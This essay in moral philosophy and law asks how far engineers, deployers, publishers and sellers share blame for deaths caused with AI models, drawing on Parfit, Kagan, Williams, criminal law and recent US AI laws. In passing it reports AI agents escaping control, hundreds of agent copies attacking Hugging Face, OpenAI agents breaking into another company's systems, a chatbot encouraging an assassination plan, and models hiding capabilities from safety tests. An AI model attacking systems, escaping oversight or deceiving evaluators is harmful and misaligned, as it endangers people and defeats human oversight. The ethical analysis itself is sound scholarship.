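This argument would probably fail. Hart and Honoré required a free choice, and the agent's freedom is doubtful if a company shaped its motives in training, set its tasks and could switch it off. Even if the agent were entirely free, an English case suggests that the people in charge of it could still be liable. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their supervising officers slept, and they damaged a yacht. The offenders were moral agents who chose to do wrong,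 but the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable because the officers had control over them and they were likely to take a boat to get away. A laboratory that lets its agents escape is in much the same position as those officers, except that it also created the agents.

Zimmerman's point applies here too. If the agent deserved blame, that would not by itself reduce the Deployer's. A company may therefore gain very little protection by arguing that its AI is a person, and in California the statute would stop it from using the AI's autonomy as a defence anyway.

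An AI system that was a moral agent could also be an accomplice. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it answered, "That's very wise." Police later arrested Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. Krook thinks that a person who had encouraged Chail like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. If the chatbot was a moral agent, it was an accomplice, and the company that made it had helped an accomplice.

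Counting the agents would also be difficult. The 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face were copies of two models, mostly of one. If each running copy is a separate moral agent, hundreds of them did wrong and those that refused deserve some credit. If the model is the agent, the same agent may have both joined the attack and refused to join it, and we have no settled way of assigning blame in that case.

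## Does it excuse the helper that someone else would have done it?

A helper may say that the wrong would have happened without her. The Engineer could mean that her share of the work was too small to matter, that another engineer would have taken her place, or that a rival laboratory would have built the same model anyway. Any one of these claims can be true when the others are false, though people often treat them as one. A chief scientist may do a large share of the work and still have a deputy who could do it equally well, while a junior programmer may contribute very little and yet be hard to replace. And if no rival would build the model, closing the laboratory could prevent the disaster even if every employee is replaceable.

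Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments about how little one person's act matters. He thought most of us don't take it very seriously when we consider actual cases, but that it is very hard to refute, especially for people who judge decisions mainly by their consequences.

Strictly speaking, none of the three claims is an excuse. Someone who offers an excuse denies having had enough control or knowledge to be at fault, and an engineer who says she was replaceable may have had enough of both. She is claiming that her act did little or no harm, so it was not wrong, or was less wrong than it looks.

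### Many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the phrase "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 paper about public officials. So many officials contribute to what a government does, and in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person did and knew, because whoever is at the top may have known nothing about it, and blaming the whole organisation treats the clerk who objected like the one who drafted the policy.

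Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The software had errors, the designers had left out physical safety devices that earlier models had, and the manufacturer was slow to believe the hospitals. No single mistake explains the deaths, and Nissenbaum worried that people would conclude from such cases that nobody was accountable.

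When many people are involved, outsiders have difficulty finding out who did what, but a person who ignored a warning usually knows that she ignored it. If the Engineer's only point is that she had 999 colleagues, she has given us a reason to investigate carefully, but no reason to think she did nothing wrong.

### Small shares

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, listed dividing a group's effect equally among its members as one of five "mistakes in moral mathematics". Counted this way, if 1,000 engineers build a model that leads to 10,000 deaths, each has ten deaths to answer for. In Parfit's example, floodwater is rising around a hundred miners, who can be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise a lift. Four people are already on their way. If I join them, my share of the rescue is twenty lives, but I could go elsewhere and save ten other people by myself. Counting by shares,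 I should join, and those ten people die even though the miners would have been saved without me.

Parfit says we should instead compare what happens if a person acts with what happens if she doesn't. The figure of ten deaths doesn't measure that difference for the Engineer. If the model would have failed without her, all 10,000 deaths depended on her, though they may have depended on many of her colleagues too. If it would have worked just as well without her, none of the deaths depended on her.

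Parfit thought it was a mistake to consider only the effects of a single act, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Suppose that X and Y each fire a fatal shot at the same person at the same moment. Neither makes a difference, since the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and an uninvolved stranger had all acted differently, but the stranger isn't one of the killers, because X and Y could have prevented the death without him.

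This explains how the engineers can act wrongly together even if none of them was necessary. It is harder to say who belongs to the group. If the laboratory could have managed without any 50 of its engineers but not without any 51, many different groups of 51 could have stopped the work. Parfit raises a similar difficulty when five people stand on the platform and four would have been enough. He deals with such cases partly by asking what each person had reason to believe at the time.

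The Engineer usually won't know whether her work will matter. Parfit thinks she must not ignore even a tiny chance that it will, if enough lives depend on it. We may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million. If each of many components in many reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there would soon be a catastrophe.

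### Contributions nobody can notice

Some contributions seem too small to matter even when they are certain to have an effect. The best-known example is Glover's, whose villains Pomona College's lecture notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) call the baked bean bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes only one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover's "principle of divisibility" holds that if it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each act does a hundredth of the harm. The principle is less open to Parfit's objection about the miners here, because each bandit does remove some beans.

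In Parfit's own version, a thousand torturers each press a button that flips one switch on each of a thousand machines. Each switch increases a victim's pain by an amount too small to feel, but together they cause agony. Parfit thinks each torturer acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim alone.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that such cases are impossible, because at least one of the acts must make a difference that someone can perceive. He begins with an easier case, in which a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A shopper who buys one doesn't know how many other people will buy chickens that day, so she has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order. That order would make 25 more chickens suffer, so on average her purchase makes one more chicken suffer. Although most purchases make no difference, she still has to count hers as if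 it affected one chicken.

Kagan then argues that the torture machine must work in a similar way. The victim says he is not in pain when no switches are on, and says he is when a thousand are on. If no single switch made a difference he could notice, his answer would never change, and he would still deny being in pain with all thousand on. So at least one switch must make a perceptible difference, and since nobody knows which, each torturer risks being the one who turns it.

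In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky doubts that a change in the victim's answer has to reflect a change in what he feels, because "in pain" is a vague description and he has to stop saying "no" somewhere. Likewise, there may be no precise number of fish whose removal makes a fishery collapse. She adds that even if some switch causes a perceptible change, the change might be slight. If there is only one victim, the expected harm from each torturer could be so small that a trivial benefit to the torturer would outweigh it. A consequentialist could answer that if a thousand trivial benefits outweigh one person's agony, the outcome isn't bad. I doubt many people would be happy with this answer.

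Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes the easier half of Kagan's argument. In real supply chains, shops throw away unsold food and suppliers hold extra stock, so a single purchase may be much less likely to change anything than the average effect suggests.

Nefsky's objections matter less for the Engineer than for the torturers, since death, unlike pain, is not a matter of degree. Even if the Engineer's work improves the model by an amount nobody could notice, it may affect whether a particular person dies. She is therefore more like Kagan's shopper, who may or may not make a large difference. Budolfson's objection helps her more, because a laboratory with plenty of staff may lose one engineer and still release the same model on the same day.

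### If someone else would take the job

Kagan accepts an exception when a buyer knows that their purchase will make no difference. Suppose I know that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. The butcher will order two crates whether or not I become the 67th, so a consequentialist has no objection to my buying a chicken, at least if it doesn't encourage anybody else. An engineer who knew that an equally good candidate would take her place would be in the same position. But she would seldom know that, so we need to consider how likely such a replacement is.

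Suppose that by taking a job, the Engineer would raise the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by one in ten million (an invented number). If nobody else would do the work, the expected number of deaths from her taking the job is 8 billion divided by ten million, or 800. If there is a 99% chance that an equally careful replacement would do it instead, she makes a difference only in the remaining 1% of cases, so the expected number falls to 8. If the replacement is still 99% likely but would be more careless, raising the chance by 1.2 in ten million, she saves about 150 lives in expectation by taking the job.

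| What happens if she refuses | Expected deaths if she refuses | Expected deaths if she accepts | Difference she makes by accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the work | 0 | 800 | 800 more |
| 50% chance of an equal replacement | 400 | 800 | 400 more |
| 99% chance of an equal replacement | 792 | 800 | 8 more |
| 99% chance of a more careless replacement | about 950 | 800 | about 150 fewer |

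These estimates are all proportional to how much the Engineer would raise the chance that AI kills everyone, which nobody knows. If she would raise it by only one in a trillion, the expected toll without a replacement is less than a hundredth of a death. But one in ten million isn't an unreasonably high guess for someone who thinks AI could kill everyone. If 100,000 people together created a 10% chance of that, their average contribution would be one in a million, and an engineer who knew nothing special about her own work might reasonably start from the average.

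Even with a 99% chance of being replaced, the Engineer has a lot to justify. Nobody thinks a good salary is an adequate reason to kill eight people. She might reply that the same model could help to cure cancer, but then she has to apply the same discount to the cures. Parfit says that if I can save either J's life or K's arm, and someone else will certainly save J if I don't, I should save K's arm. If another engineer would have made nearly the same contribution to medicine, the Engineer can claim credit for only about 1% of it. But her salary would go to somebody else if she refused, so she can count all of it as a gain.

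I think 99% is also too high for most skilled work. If AI companies pay researchers six- or seven-figure salaries, they presumably don't think the next candidate is just as good. Also, if the Engineer accepts the job, the careless candidate may go to a rival laboratory and be careless there, so the 150 lives she thought she was saving may still be at risk.

The last row of the table also makes it too easy to justify taking the job. With a 99% chance of replacement, the result changes sign once the other candidate is about 1% more dangerous than she is, and anyone who wants a job can persuade herself that she is 1% more careful than the competition. If the chance of replacement is only 50%, the other candidate has to be twice as dangerous for the sign to change, which is much harder to believe without evidence.

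Parfit's point about sets of acts doesn't help much with replacements. X and Y both fired their guns, but the Engineer's replacement has done nothing except be willing to take a job that nobody offered him. It would be strange to say that she and he together harmed anyone. Her colleagues did act, so she may still belong to a group that caused harm. But if replacements were waiting for all of them, a consequentialist has to rely on the expected deaths instead.

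### George the chemist

Bernard Williams thought this kind of calculation leaves out something important. In *Utilitarianism*, a 1973 book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart, he describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George has poor health and small children, and his wife has to work, which puts great strain on the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on even if George refuses, and that the job will then go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. This is partly why the older chemist wants George to take it.

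A utilitarian has to say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thinks this is wrong. He traces the mistake to what he calls negative responsibility, the view that I am just as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. If that is true, what George should do with his working life can depend on the zeal of a man he has never met. But George's opposition to such weapons may be one of the things his life is about, rather than one more preference to add to everyone else's. Williams says that asking him to give it up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better results is an attack on his integrity, because it separates what he does from his own convictions.

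Some utilitarians would reach the same verdict by arguing that George would be miserable in the job or would set a bad example. Williams rejects both arguments. If taking the job were right, George's misery about it would be irrational by utilitarian standards, so utilitarians could not consistently give it much weight. And George isn't prominent enough for many people to follow his example. Williams also answers the charge that someone like George is just being squeamish. The charge assumes that his reluctance is only an unpleasant feeling, whereas to George it expresses the thought that the work is wrong.

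Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other example, a traveller, Jim, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty people. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one, and the prisoners beg him to accept. Williams suspects that Jim should accept, as the utilitarian says, but denies that this is obvious. So an engineer who could save a large number of people by taking a job might have to take it, however much she hated the work. But she would mostly be guessing about what an unknown replacement would do, whereas Jim knows that all twenty prisoners will be shot if he refuses.

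The argument supports George's refusal, but it doesn't show that he would be to blame for accepting. It applies even less to an engineer who sees nothing wrong with her laboratory, since she has no conviction to betray. But Williams starts from the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If he is right, a helper can't excuse her own conduct by pointing to what someone else would have done in her place.

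### What the number of deaths leaves out

A non-consequentialist would accept the table's death counts but object that it leaves out who brings the deaths about. A thief who takes a wallet from a park bench still has to give it back, even if a second thief was about to take it. Gardner's arms dealer and Kutz's airmen at Dresden could not excuse themselves by saying that the harm would have happened without them, and on this view the Engineer cannot either.

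The victims' families would have a complaint against the people who built the model, including the helper. She could hardly refer them to the man who would have taken her place, since he spent those years in another job. At most, she could say that the victims would have been no better off if she had refused. That may be true, but it would also be true of someone who shot a man just before another gunman could.

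The helper may also be treating others unfairly. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describes Glover's contrast between someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, and someone who doesn't vote, which makes nobody else work harder. It objects that not doing your part can be unfair even in the second kind of case. Suppose 20 engineers turn down a well-paid job because they think the project is too dangerous, and the 21st accepts it. She benefits from a vacancy that the others left open on principle, which seems unfair to them even if a 22nd engineer was ready to take the job.

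It can still matter whether a harm was going to happen anyway. In another of Parfit's cases, X has tricked me into drinking a poison that will kill me painfully within minutes. Y can save your life, but only by doing something that kills me at once and without pain. Parfit thinks that Y should do it and that X is the real murderer. The fact that I am about to die helps to justify what Y does because Y uses the opportunity to save you. Y could not have defended shooting me for fun by pointing to the poison. Likewise, a helper who says the disaster was coming anyway should be able to say what good she did that refusing would not have done.

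### The race between laboratories

An executive can say that another company would have done the work, though not that another engineer would have. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how this reasoning could lead people into a disaster that none of them wants. A researcher at OpenAI might think that AI will probably kill everyone, but that if she leaves, OpenAI will probably destroy the world anyway, and if OpenAI closes, Google will. Staying gets her a very large salary and, if everyone survives, perhaps some power and fame. Everyone in her position has an incentive to stay, so together they build the AI that each of them thinks will probably kill everyone.

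Elon Musk has publicly given a version of this reasoning. He had warned that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes", but said in 2025 that he had been dragging his feet until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people make too much of this explanation. They put more weight on optimism and on a culture that has grown used to extreme risks. Engineers generally design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many people who quote such numbers don't really feel what they mean.

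They are also suspicious of the argument that China will build the technology if American companies don't. They write that researchers didn't give this reason when OpenAI began, and that someone who really thought both outcomes were terrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. They admit that they are guessing about people's motives. A reason can still be good if someone thinks of it late, so we should consider the strongest version of the argument.

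A September 2026 NDTV commentary gives three reasons why companies keep developing AI. Some people at these companies think the benefits are worth the risk. Some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. And some think that if they slow down, someone else will build it anyway, so it is better for the "responsible one" to build it first. They may also fear that rivals would secretly break any agreement.

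The racers' best defence combines the last two reasons. A careful laboratory at the front of the field can study the most capable systems and use some of its lead to make them safe. If it withdraws, it leaves that work to people who care less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of everyone dying is 10% if a careless laboratory wins and 8% if a careful one does. The difference amounts to 160 million lives in expectation. An executive who believed this could reasonably say that withdrawing would be irresponsible, and it isn't enough to reply that he would avoid contributing to the danger himself.

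But this assumes that the careless laboratory behaves the same way with or without a competitor. Suppose that competition makes it hurry, raising its risk from 10% to 13%, and that each laboratory is equally likely to win. The overall risk is then the average of 8% and 13%, or 10.5%. By entering the race, the careful laboratory has added half a percentage point to the risk, or 40 million expected deaths, even though it is the more careful of the two. An executive who uses this defence has to consider how his company affects its rivals as well as how it compares with them.

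He also has to be right about the comparison. According to the same commentary, each company doubts its rivals' judgement. If four companies are all racing because each believes it is the safest, at least three are mistaken, unless there is a tie. The mistaken ones presumably feel just as responsible as the one that is right.

Companies in the AI race have somewhat more choice than they sometimes suggest. According to the commentary, OpenAI paused its most advanced training after its agents broke into another company's systems, and hundreds of AI company employees signed an open letter in July calling for a slowdown. A company that can pause for its own reasons can't claim that competition leaves it no choice, though it can still argue that a short pause sets it back far less than leaving the race for good.

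### Can everyone use the excuse?

If a hundred qualified people want one job, each can truthfully say that somebody else would take it, but this isn't true of the whole group, because nobody else is left. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) calls this structure an "each/we dilemma" when everyone acts rightly by the standards of some moral theory but together they bring about something bad. A moral theory has a problem if people can follow it successfully and still cause a catastrophe.

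If everyone else is determined to cause the harm whatever I do, trying to cooperate alone would be pointless. On the same account, the fault then lies with the others, not with the theory that permits me to give up. This seems right, but someone can use this excuse only if the others really are determined, and those others can't use it themselves if they would have gone ahead in any case.

Suppose there are only two laboratories, and each says it is building a dangerous system only because the other will. If both are sincere, each would stop if it were sure the other would too. Parfit describes a choice with this structure, in which it is best if both people do one thing, second-best if both do another, and bad if they do different things. If both laboratories race, each has done the best it could given what the other did, but together they could have done better. Parfit says that someone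 in this position ought to ask whether she belongs to a group that could have done better. If she could have persuaded the group to do better, she ought to have done so. A laboratory therefore has a weak claim that it had no alternative if it has never seriously offered to stop if its rivals do, with some way for each side to check on the other. Its claim is much stronger if it has made that offer and its rivals have refused.

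Kantians would ask what would happen if everyone acted on the helper's principle. Parfit points out that a helper can seem to pass this test if her principle is to ignore an act's harm only when she knows the act makes no difference. She can will that everyone follow this principle, since by definition no such act makes things worse. But a principle like "take the job if someone else certainly would" is partly self-fulfilling. If a hundred candidates would take the job, each is replaceable because the other 99 are willing, and some of them may be willing only because they accept the same principle. If all hundred refused such work regardless of who else might do it, the job would stay unfilled.

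This also means that a person's replaceability can change. If enough people refuse that the Engineer's chance of being replaced falls from 99% to 50%, the expected number of deaths from her accepting rises from 8 to 400. The Pomona notes use Glover's word "spirals" for cases where an act that seems to make no difference does make one by influencing what other people do. An engineer who counts only the deaths that depend directly on her own work will leave these effects out.

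Williams thought George was too obscure for his example to matter, and most engineers are in the same position. A public resignation may be different. The NDTV commentary describes how Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the company and its competitors were "gambling with our lives", and how more researchers then admitted that they thought AI might kill everyone. It also predicts that, unless something changes, people who quit over safety "will simply be replaced". Even so, a laboratory might fill Coxon's job quickly and have more trouble filling the next one.

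## How much must the helper have known?

An engineer who weighs her chance of being replaced already sees the danger. Many other helpers will say they did not see it or did not think it was serious. Whether this excuses them depends on what they believed and why they did not know more. Criminal lawyers have a fairly precise vocabulary for these questions, which is also useful for judging moral blame.

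### Four states of mind

The Model Penal Code of 1962 distinguishes four states of mind a person can have about a harm. In the table's examples, the harm is deaths that a model helps someone cause.

| State of mind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the harm to happen | Someone publishes a model in the hope that terrorists will use it |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain it will happen | Someone sells weights to a buyer who has explained his plan to kill people |
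| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it | An executive reads that a model helps novices make pathogens, and releases it to meet a launch date |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it | The executive never opens the test report |

The Model Penal Code treats conduct as reckless or negligent only if it falls far below what we could expect of a law-abiding or reasonable person, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. If a criminal statute doesn't mention a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness.

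Moral blame usually follows the same order, with exceptions. A man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger for fun is only reckless, since the gun will probably not fire. He still seems worse than a driver who knowingly hits one pedestrian to avoid hitting five.

Philosophers disagree about whether negligence deserves blame at all. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that it does not, because a person who is unaware of a risk has no reason, as far as she can tell, to act differently. H. L. A. Hart thought we may blame people for failing to notice a risk if they had the ability and a fair opportunity to notice it. Alexander and Ferzan's view is most attractive when an exhausted parent forgets something and the result is terrible. It is less attractive for the head of a laboratory, who accepted the job of looking for risks and has a staff and a budget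 for finding them.

None of our four helpers wanted anyone to die, so none acted with purpose, but as we saw with the doctrine of double effect, this clears them of very little. The Deployer is reckless if he skipped the test knowing that it might reveal a lethal fault, and negligent if he thought it was a formality. Holly Smith calls an act like skipping the test a "benighting act", because it leaves a person ignorant when he later does something wrong. She points out that it is hard to say what he is then to blame for. If two developers skip the same test for the same reason and only one developer's agent kills people, some philosophers blame both equally, for skipping the test. Others think the developer whose agent killed people is also to blame for the deaths.

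Running the test might not have told the Deployer much. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) argues that the tests AI companies run before a release can't show that a model is safe, because no finite number of tests covers every situation it will meet, and a model clever enough to recognise a test may hide what it can do. Häggström calls such testing, strictly speaking, useless. This is too strong for a model that isn't hiding anything, since a test that catches half of the dangerous faults is much better than none. But if a deceptive model and a safe one would both pass, a pass is no evidence that the model is safe, and a developer who understands this can't use the result to plead ignorance. Häggström's example is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, but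 that characterising the risk would take further research. OpenAI released the model anyway. The report shows that OpenAI was aware of a risk, whether or not the risk was large enough to make the release reckless.

The Publisher's state of mind depends partly on the number of users. We supposed earlier that about two of ten million users would try to make a pathogen. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%, and a Publisher who knows this is at most reckless. If users make 2,000 attempts instead, the Publisher should expect about 20 successes and can be practically certain of at least one, which the Code seems to count as knowledge.

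The American legal scholar Kenneth Simons has questioned whether such statistical knowledge is as bad as knowing that one's act will kill a particular person. A company that builds a long tunnel may be practically certain that a worker will die, but we don't regard its directors as knowing killers if they took good precautions and the tunnel is worth building. This is a fair point, but it depends on those two conditions, so a Publisher who expects 20 pathogens has to show that they took good precautions with the model and that it was worth releasing.

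The Engineer could be anywhere from innocent to reckless, depending on what information she received. If her laboratory shares its test results with only a few people, she may have had no way to learn what the model could do. A junior colleague who happened to see the results would then be more blameworthy than she is.

### Choosing not to find out

The Seller knew he could ask what the buyer wanted the weights for, but didn't. Courts call this wilful blindness and often treat it as equivalent to knowledge. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He said he had noticed the compartment but didn't know what was in it. The appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing the drug. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that for wilful blindness,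 a defendant must believe there is a high probability that some fact is true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

The Seller may not meet the first condition, because a person who buys stolen weights, though very probably up to something illegal, might be a rival developer who wants to copy the design. So the Seller could be wilfully blind to some crime while thinking mass murder unlikely. He would then be reckless about the deaths, which is still seriously wrong if he knew that the model could help someone make a pathogen.

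It is also unclear that wilful blindness is always as bad as knowledge. David Luban, an American legal ethicist, distinguishes "foxes", who avoid knowing because they mean to go ahead anyway and want a defence ready, from "ostriches", who avoid the truth out of weakness and might stop if someone made them face it. A Seller who would have sold the weights to a declared terrorist is a fox, and it is hard to see why he should be treated more leniently for not asking. An ostrich seems less bad, though not by much when a single question could have saved 10,000 people. Alexander Sarch, who has written at length about wilful ignorance, thinks it is as bad as knowledge only if the person's failure to inform himself was serious enough. On this view, someone who did not ask because he was afraid of the buyer may be less culpable than someone who knew.

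A company can arrange to avoid learning something that none of its employees would ignore if they were acting alone. Suppose a laboratory's own rules require months of extra security work after a bad result on a biology test. Its executives have a motive to postpone the test or use an easy version. Lawyers may also advise them to keep worries out of emails. An executive who agrees to this because of what the results might show is in much the same position as the driver who left the compartment closed.

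### Knowing the facts and misjudging the morality

So far the helper has not known all the facts. She might instead know exactly what a model can do but sincerely believe that publishing it is not wrong, for example because she thinks people have an absolute right to information.

The Princeton philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that such a belief often excuses. One of his examples is a slaveholder in the ancient Near East, where almost everyone took slavery for granted. The slaveholder did terrible wrong, but Rosen doubts that he is to blame, because it is hard to say what he should have done to discover his mistake. The general argument, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), and a paper that followed it, goes like this:

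1. If someone does wrong because she doesn't know it is wrong, she is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it results from some earlier failure for which she is to blame, such as refusing to listen to objections.
3. If she didn't know that the earlier failure was wrong either, the same question arises about that failure.
4. So we can trace blame back only to a moment when she did something she knew at the time she shouldn't do.

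Rosen adds that we can hardly ever be confident that there was such a moment, even in our own lives. He concludes that we should hardly ever be confident that anyone is to blame.

His colleague Elizabeth Harman rejects the first step. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), she describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people when the family's finances require it. We blame Max even if he is completely sincere. On Harman's view, people are blameworthy for wrongs that come from caring too little about what matters morally, and believing that it is fine to kill people for money is a way of caring too little about them. Ignorance of facts can excuse, because someone who puts poison in your coffee, thinking it is sugar, may care about you a great deal.

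William FitzPatrick concedes more in his reply to Rosen. He accepts that some moral ignorance excuses, but argues that people are often to blame for theirs because it comes from arrogance, laziness or self-interest that they could reasonably have been expected to correct, even if they never knowingly did anything wrong. This seems the most useful view for judging the heads of AI laboratories because, unlike the slaveholder, who may never have met anyone who questioned slavery, they read criticism of their plans every week. Harman's view looks harsh when someone has thought carefully about a hard moral question, such as how much risk we may impose on people to cure diseases sooner. She would have to say that those who honestly get the answer wrong are to blame if they act on it.

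The dispute bears on recklessness. An executive may believe that a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and that progress justifies the risk. On the usual reading of the Code, he is reckless if he is aware of the risk and it is unjustifiable, even if he thinks it is justified. Rosen might excuse him, but Harman would not. If he had honestly and carefully estimated the risk at one in a billion, he would be ignorant of a fact, and both would excuse him.

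### Suppliers in court

A British military court in Hamburg held the best-known trial of a supplier in March 1946. Bruno Tesch owned a pest-control firm that supplied Zyklon B, a cyanide gas with a legitimate use against lice and other vermin. The SS used it to murder people at Auschwitz. The prosecution charged Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and a technician, Joachim Drosihn, with supplying the gas "well knowing" how the SS would use it. The court's legal adviser told it to decide whether the gas had killed Allied nationals, whether the firm had supplied it, and whether the accused knew what it was for, but not whether they wanted anyone to die. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British hanged them. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch recorded discussing the killing of Jews with gas. The evidence against Weinbacher was less direct,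 but he ran the firm while Tesch travelled, and the court could infer his knowledge from the large deliveries to Auschwitz.

Drosihn was acquitted after the adviser told the court that even full knowledge could not make him guilty unless he was in a position to influence or prevent the supply of gas. This test would protect many engineers. It seems too generous as a test of moral blame, because someone who can't stop a delivery can usually stop working on it. But it supports the intuition that the Engineer is less to blame than the person who decided to publish.

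American courts have been more reluctant to treat a supplier's knowledge as enough. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that the Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group.

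The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It said aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. The platforms were open to almost everybody, had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and had no particular connection with the nightclub attack. At most, they had failed to stop people from misusing a general service. The Court worried that if this were enough, a telephone company could be liable for the crimes its customers plan over the phone. In 2025 it applied similar reasoning in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, where Mexico had accused American gun makers of knowing that some dealers supplied drug cartels.

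The Court left room for exceptions, such as suppliers of unusually dangerous goods. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a company sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could have needed. The size of the orders showed that he wasn't buying the tablets only for his patients, and the company had encouraged him to order that much.

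A Publisher could cite *Taamneh*, because he offered the weights to everyone and gave the stranger no special help. The victims' lawyers would say that a model known to help novices make pathogens is closer to morphine than to a social network. The Publisher is unlike Tesch, who knew which customer was killing people and kept delivering. The Seller is closer to Tesch if he suspected the worst. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers also has a harder time than Twitter did claiming to be passive, because the chatbot writes a new answer to each question.

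These cases show what a supplier must know before a court will treat him as an accomplice, but they don't settle how much he must know to deserve blame. The judges in *Taamneh* had to consider how a broad rule would affect every bank and telephone company, and that effect is a reason to limit liability even when a supplier behaved badly.

### What the new AI laws ask

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, including its storage or deployment, will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the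 model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder.

The legislature's wording covers helpers, since a developer can materially contribute to deaths that a stranger causes, and "foreseeable" describes what the developer could have known. The Act requires large developers to publish a framework for handling such risks and to report serious incidents, and the state can fine them for breaking these rules, but it doesn't make them liable to the victims. Because the definition describes the risks to look for, developers will find it harder to say later that nobody had thought of them.

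New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition, covering harm to at least 100 people "caused or materially enabled by" a developer's model. Amendments then brought the definition close to California's, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the earlier text, harm inflicted by a human being counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Under the second condition, the harm would not count as the Publisher's if a pathogen was foreseeable but improbable. That seems the wrong result for a risk of mass death, where a 2% chance can be far too high.

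California's definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. OpenAI uses the same reasoning to defend itself against lawsuits that involve far fewer deaths.

### Suits against OpenAI

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Uthmeier said ChatGPT had advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on ammunition and on when and where he would find the most people. Ikner pleaded not guilty. Uthmeier promised to find out "who knew what, designed what or should have known what".

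His list covers several levels of knowledge and intent. Mondaq's *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers* explains that a prosecutor could try to show that the developer intended the wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. Florida follows the usual American rule for accomplices, so juries normally have to find that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen. It is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI intended that. If an employee ignored a known risk, a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence would fit more easily than murder. "Should have known" describes negligence, which leads to a civil suit more often than to prison.

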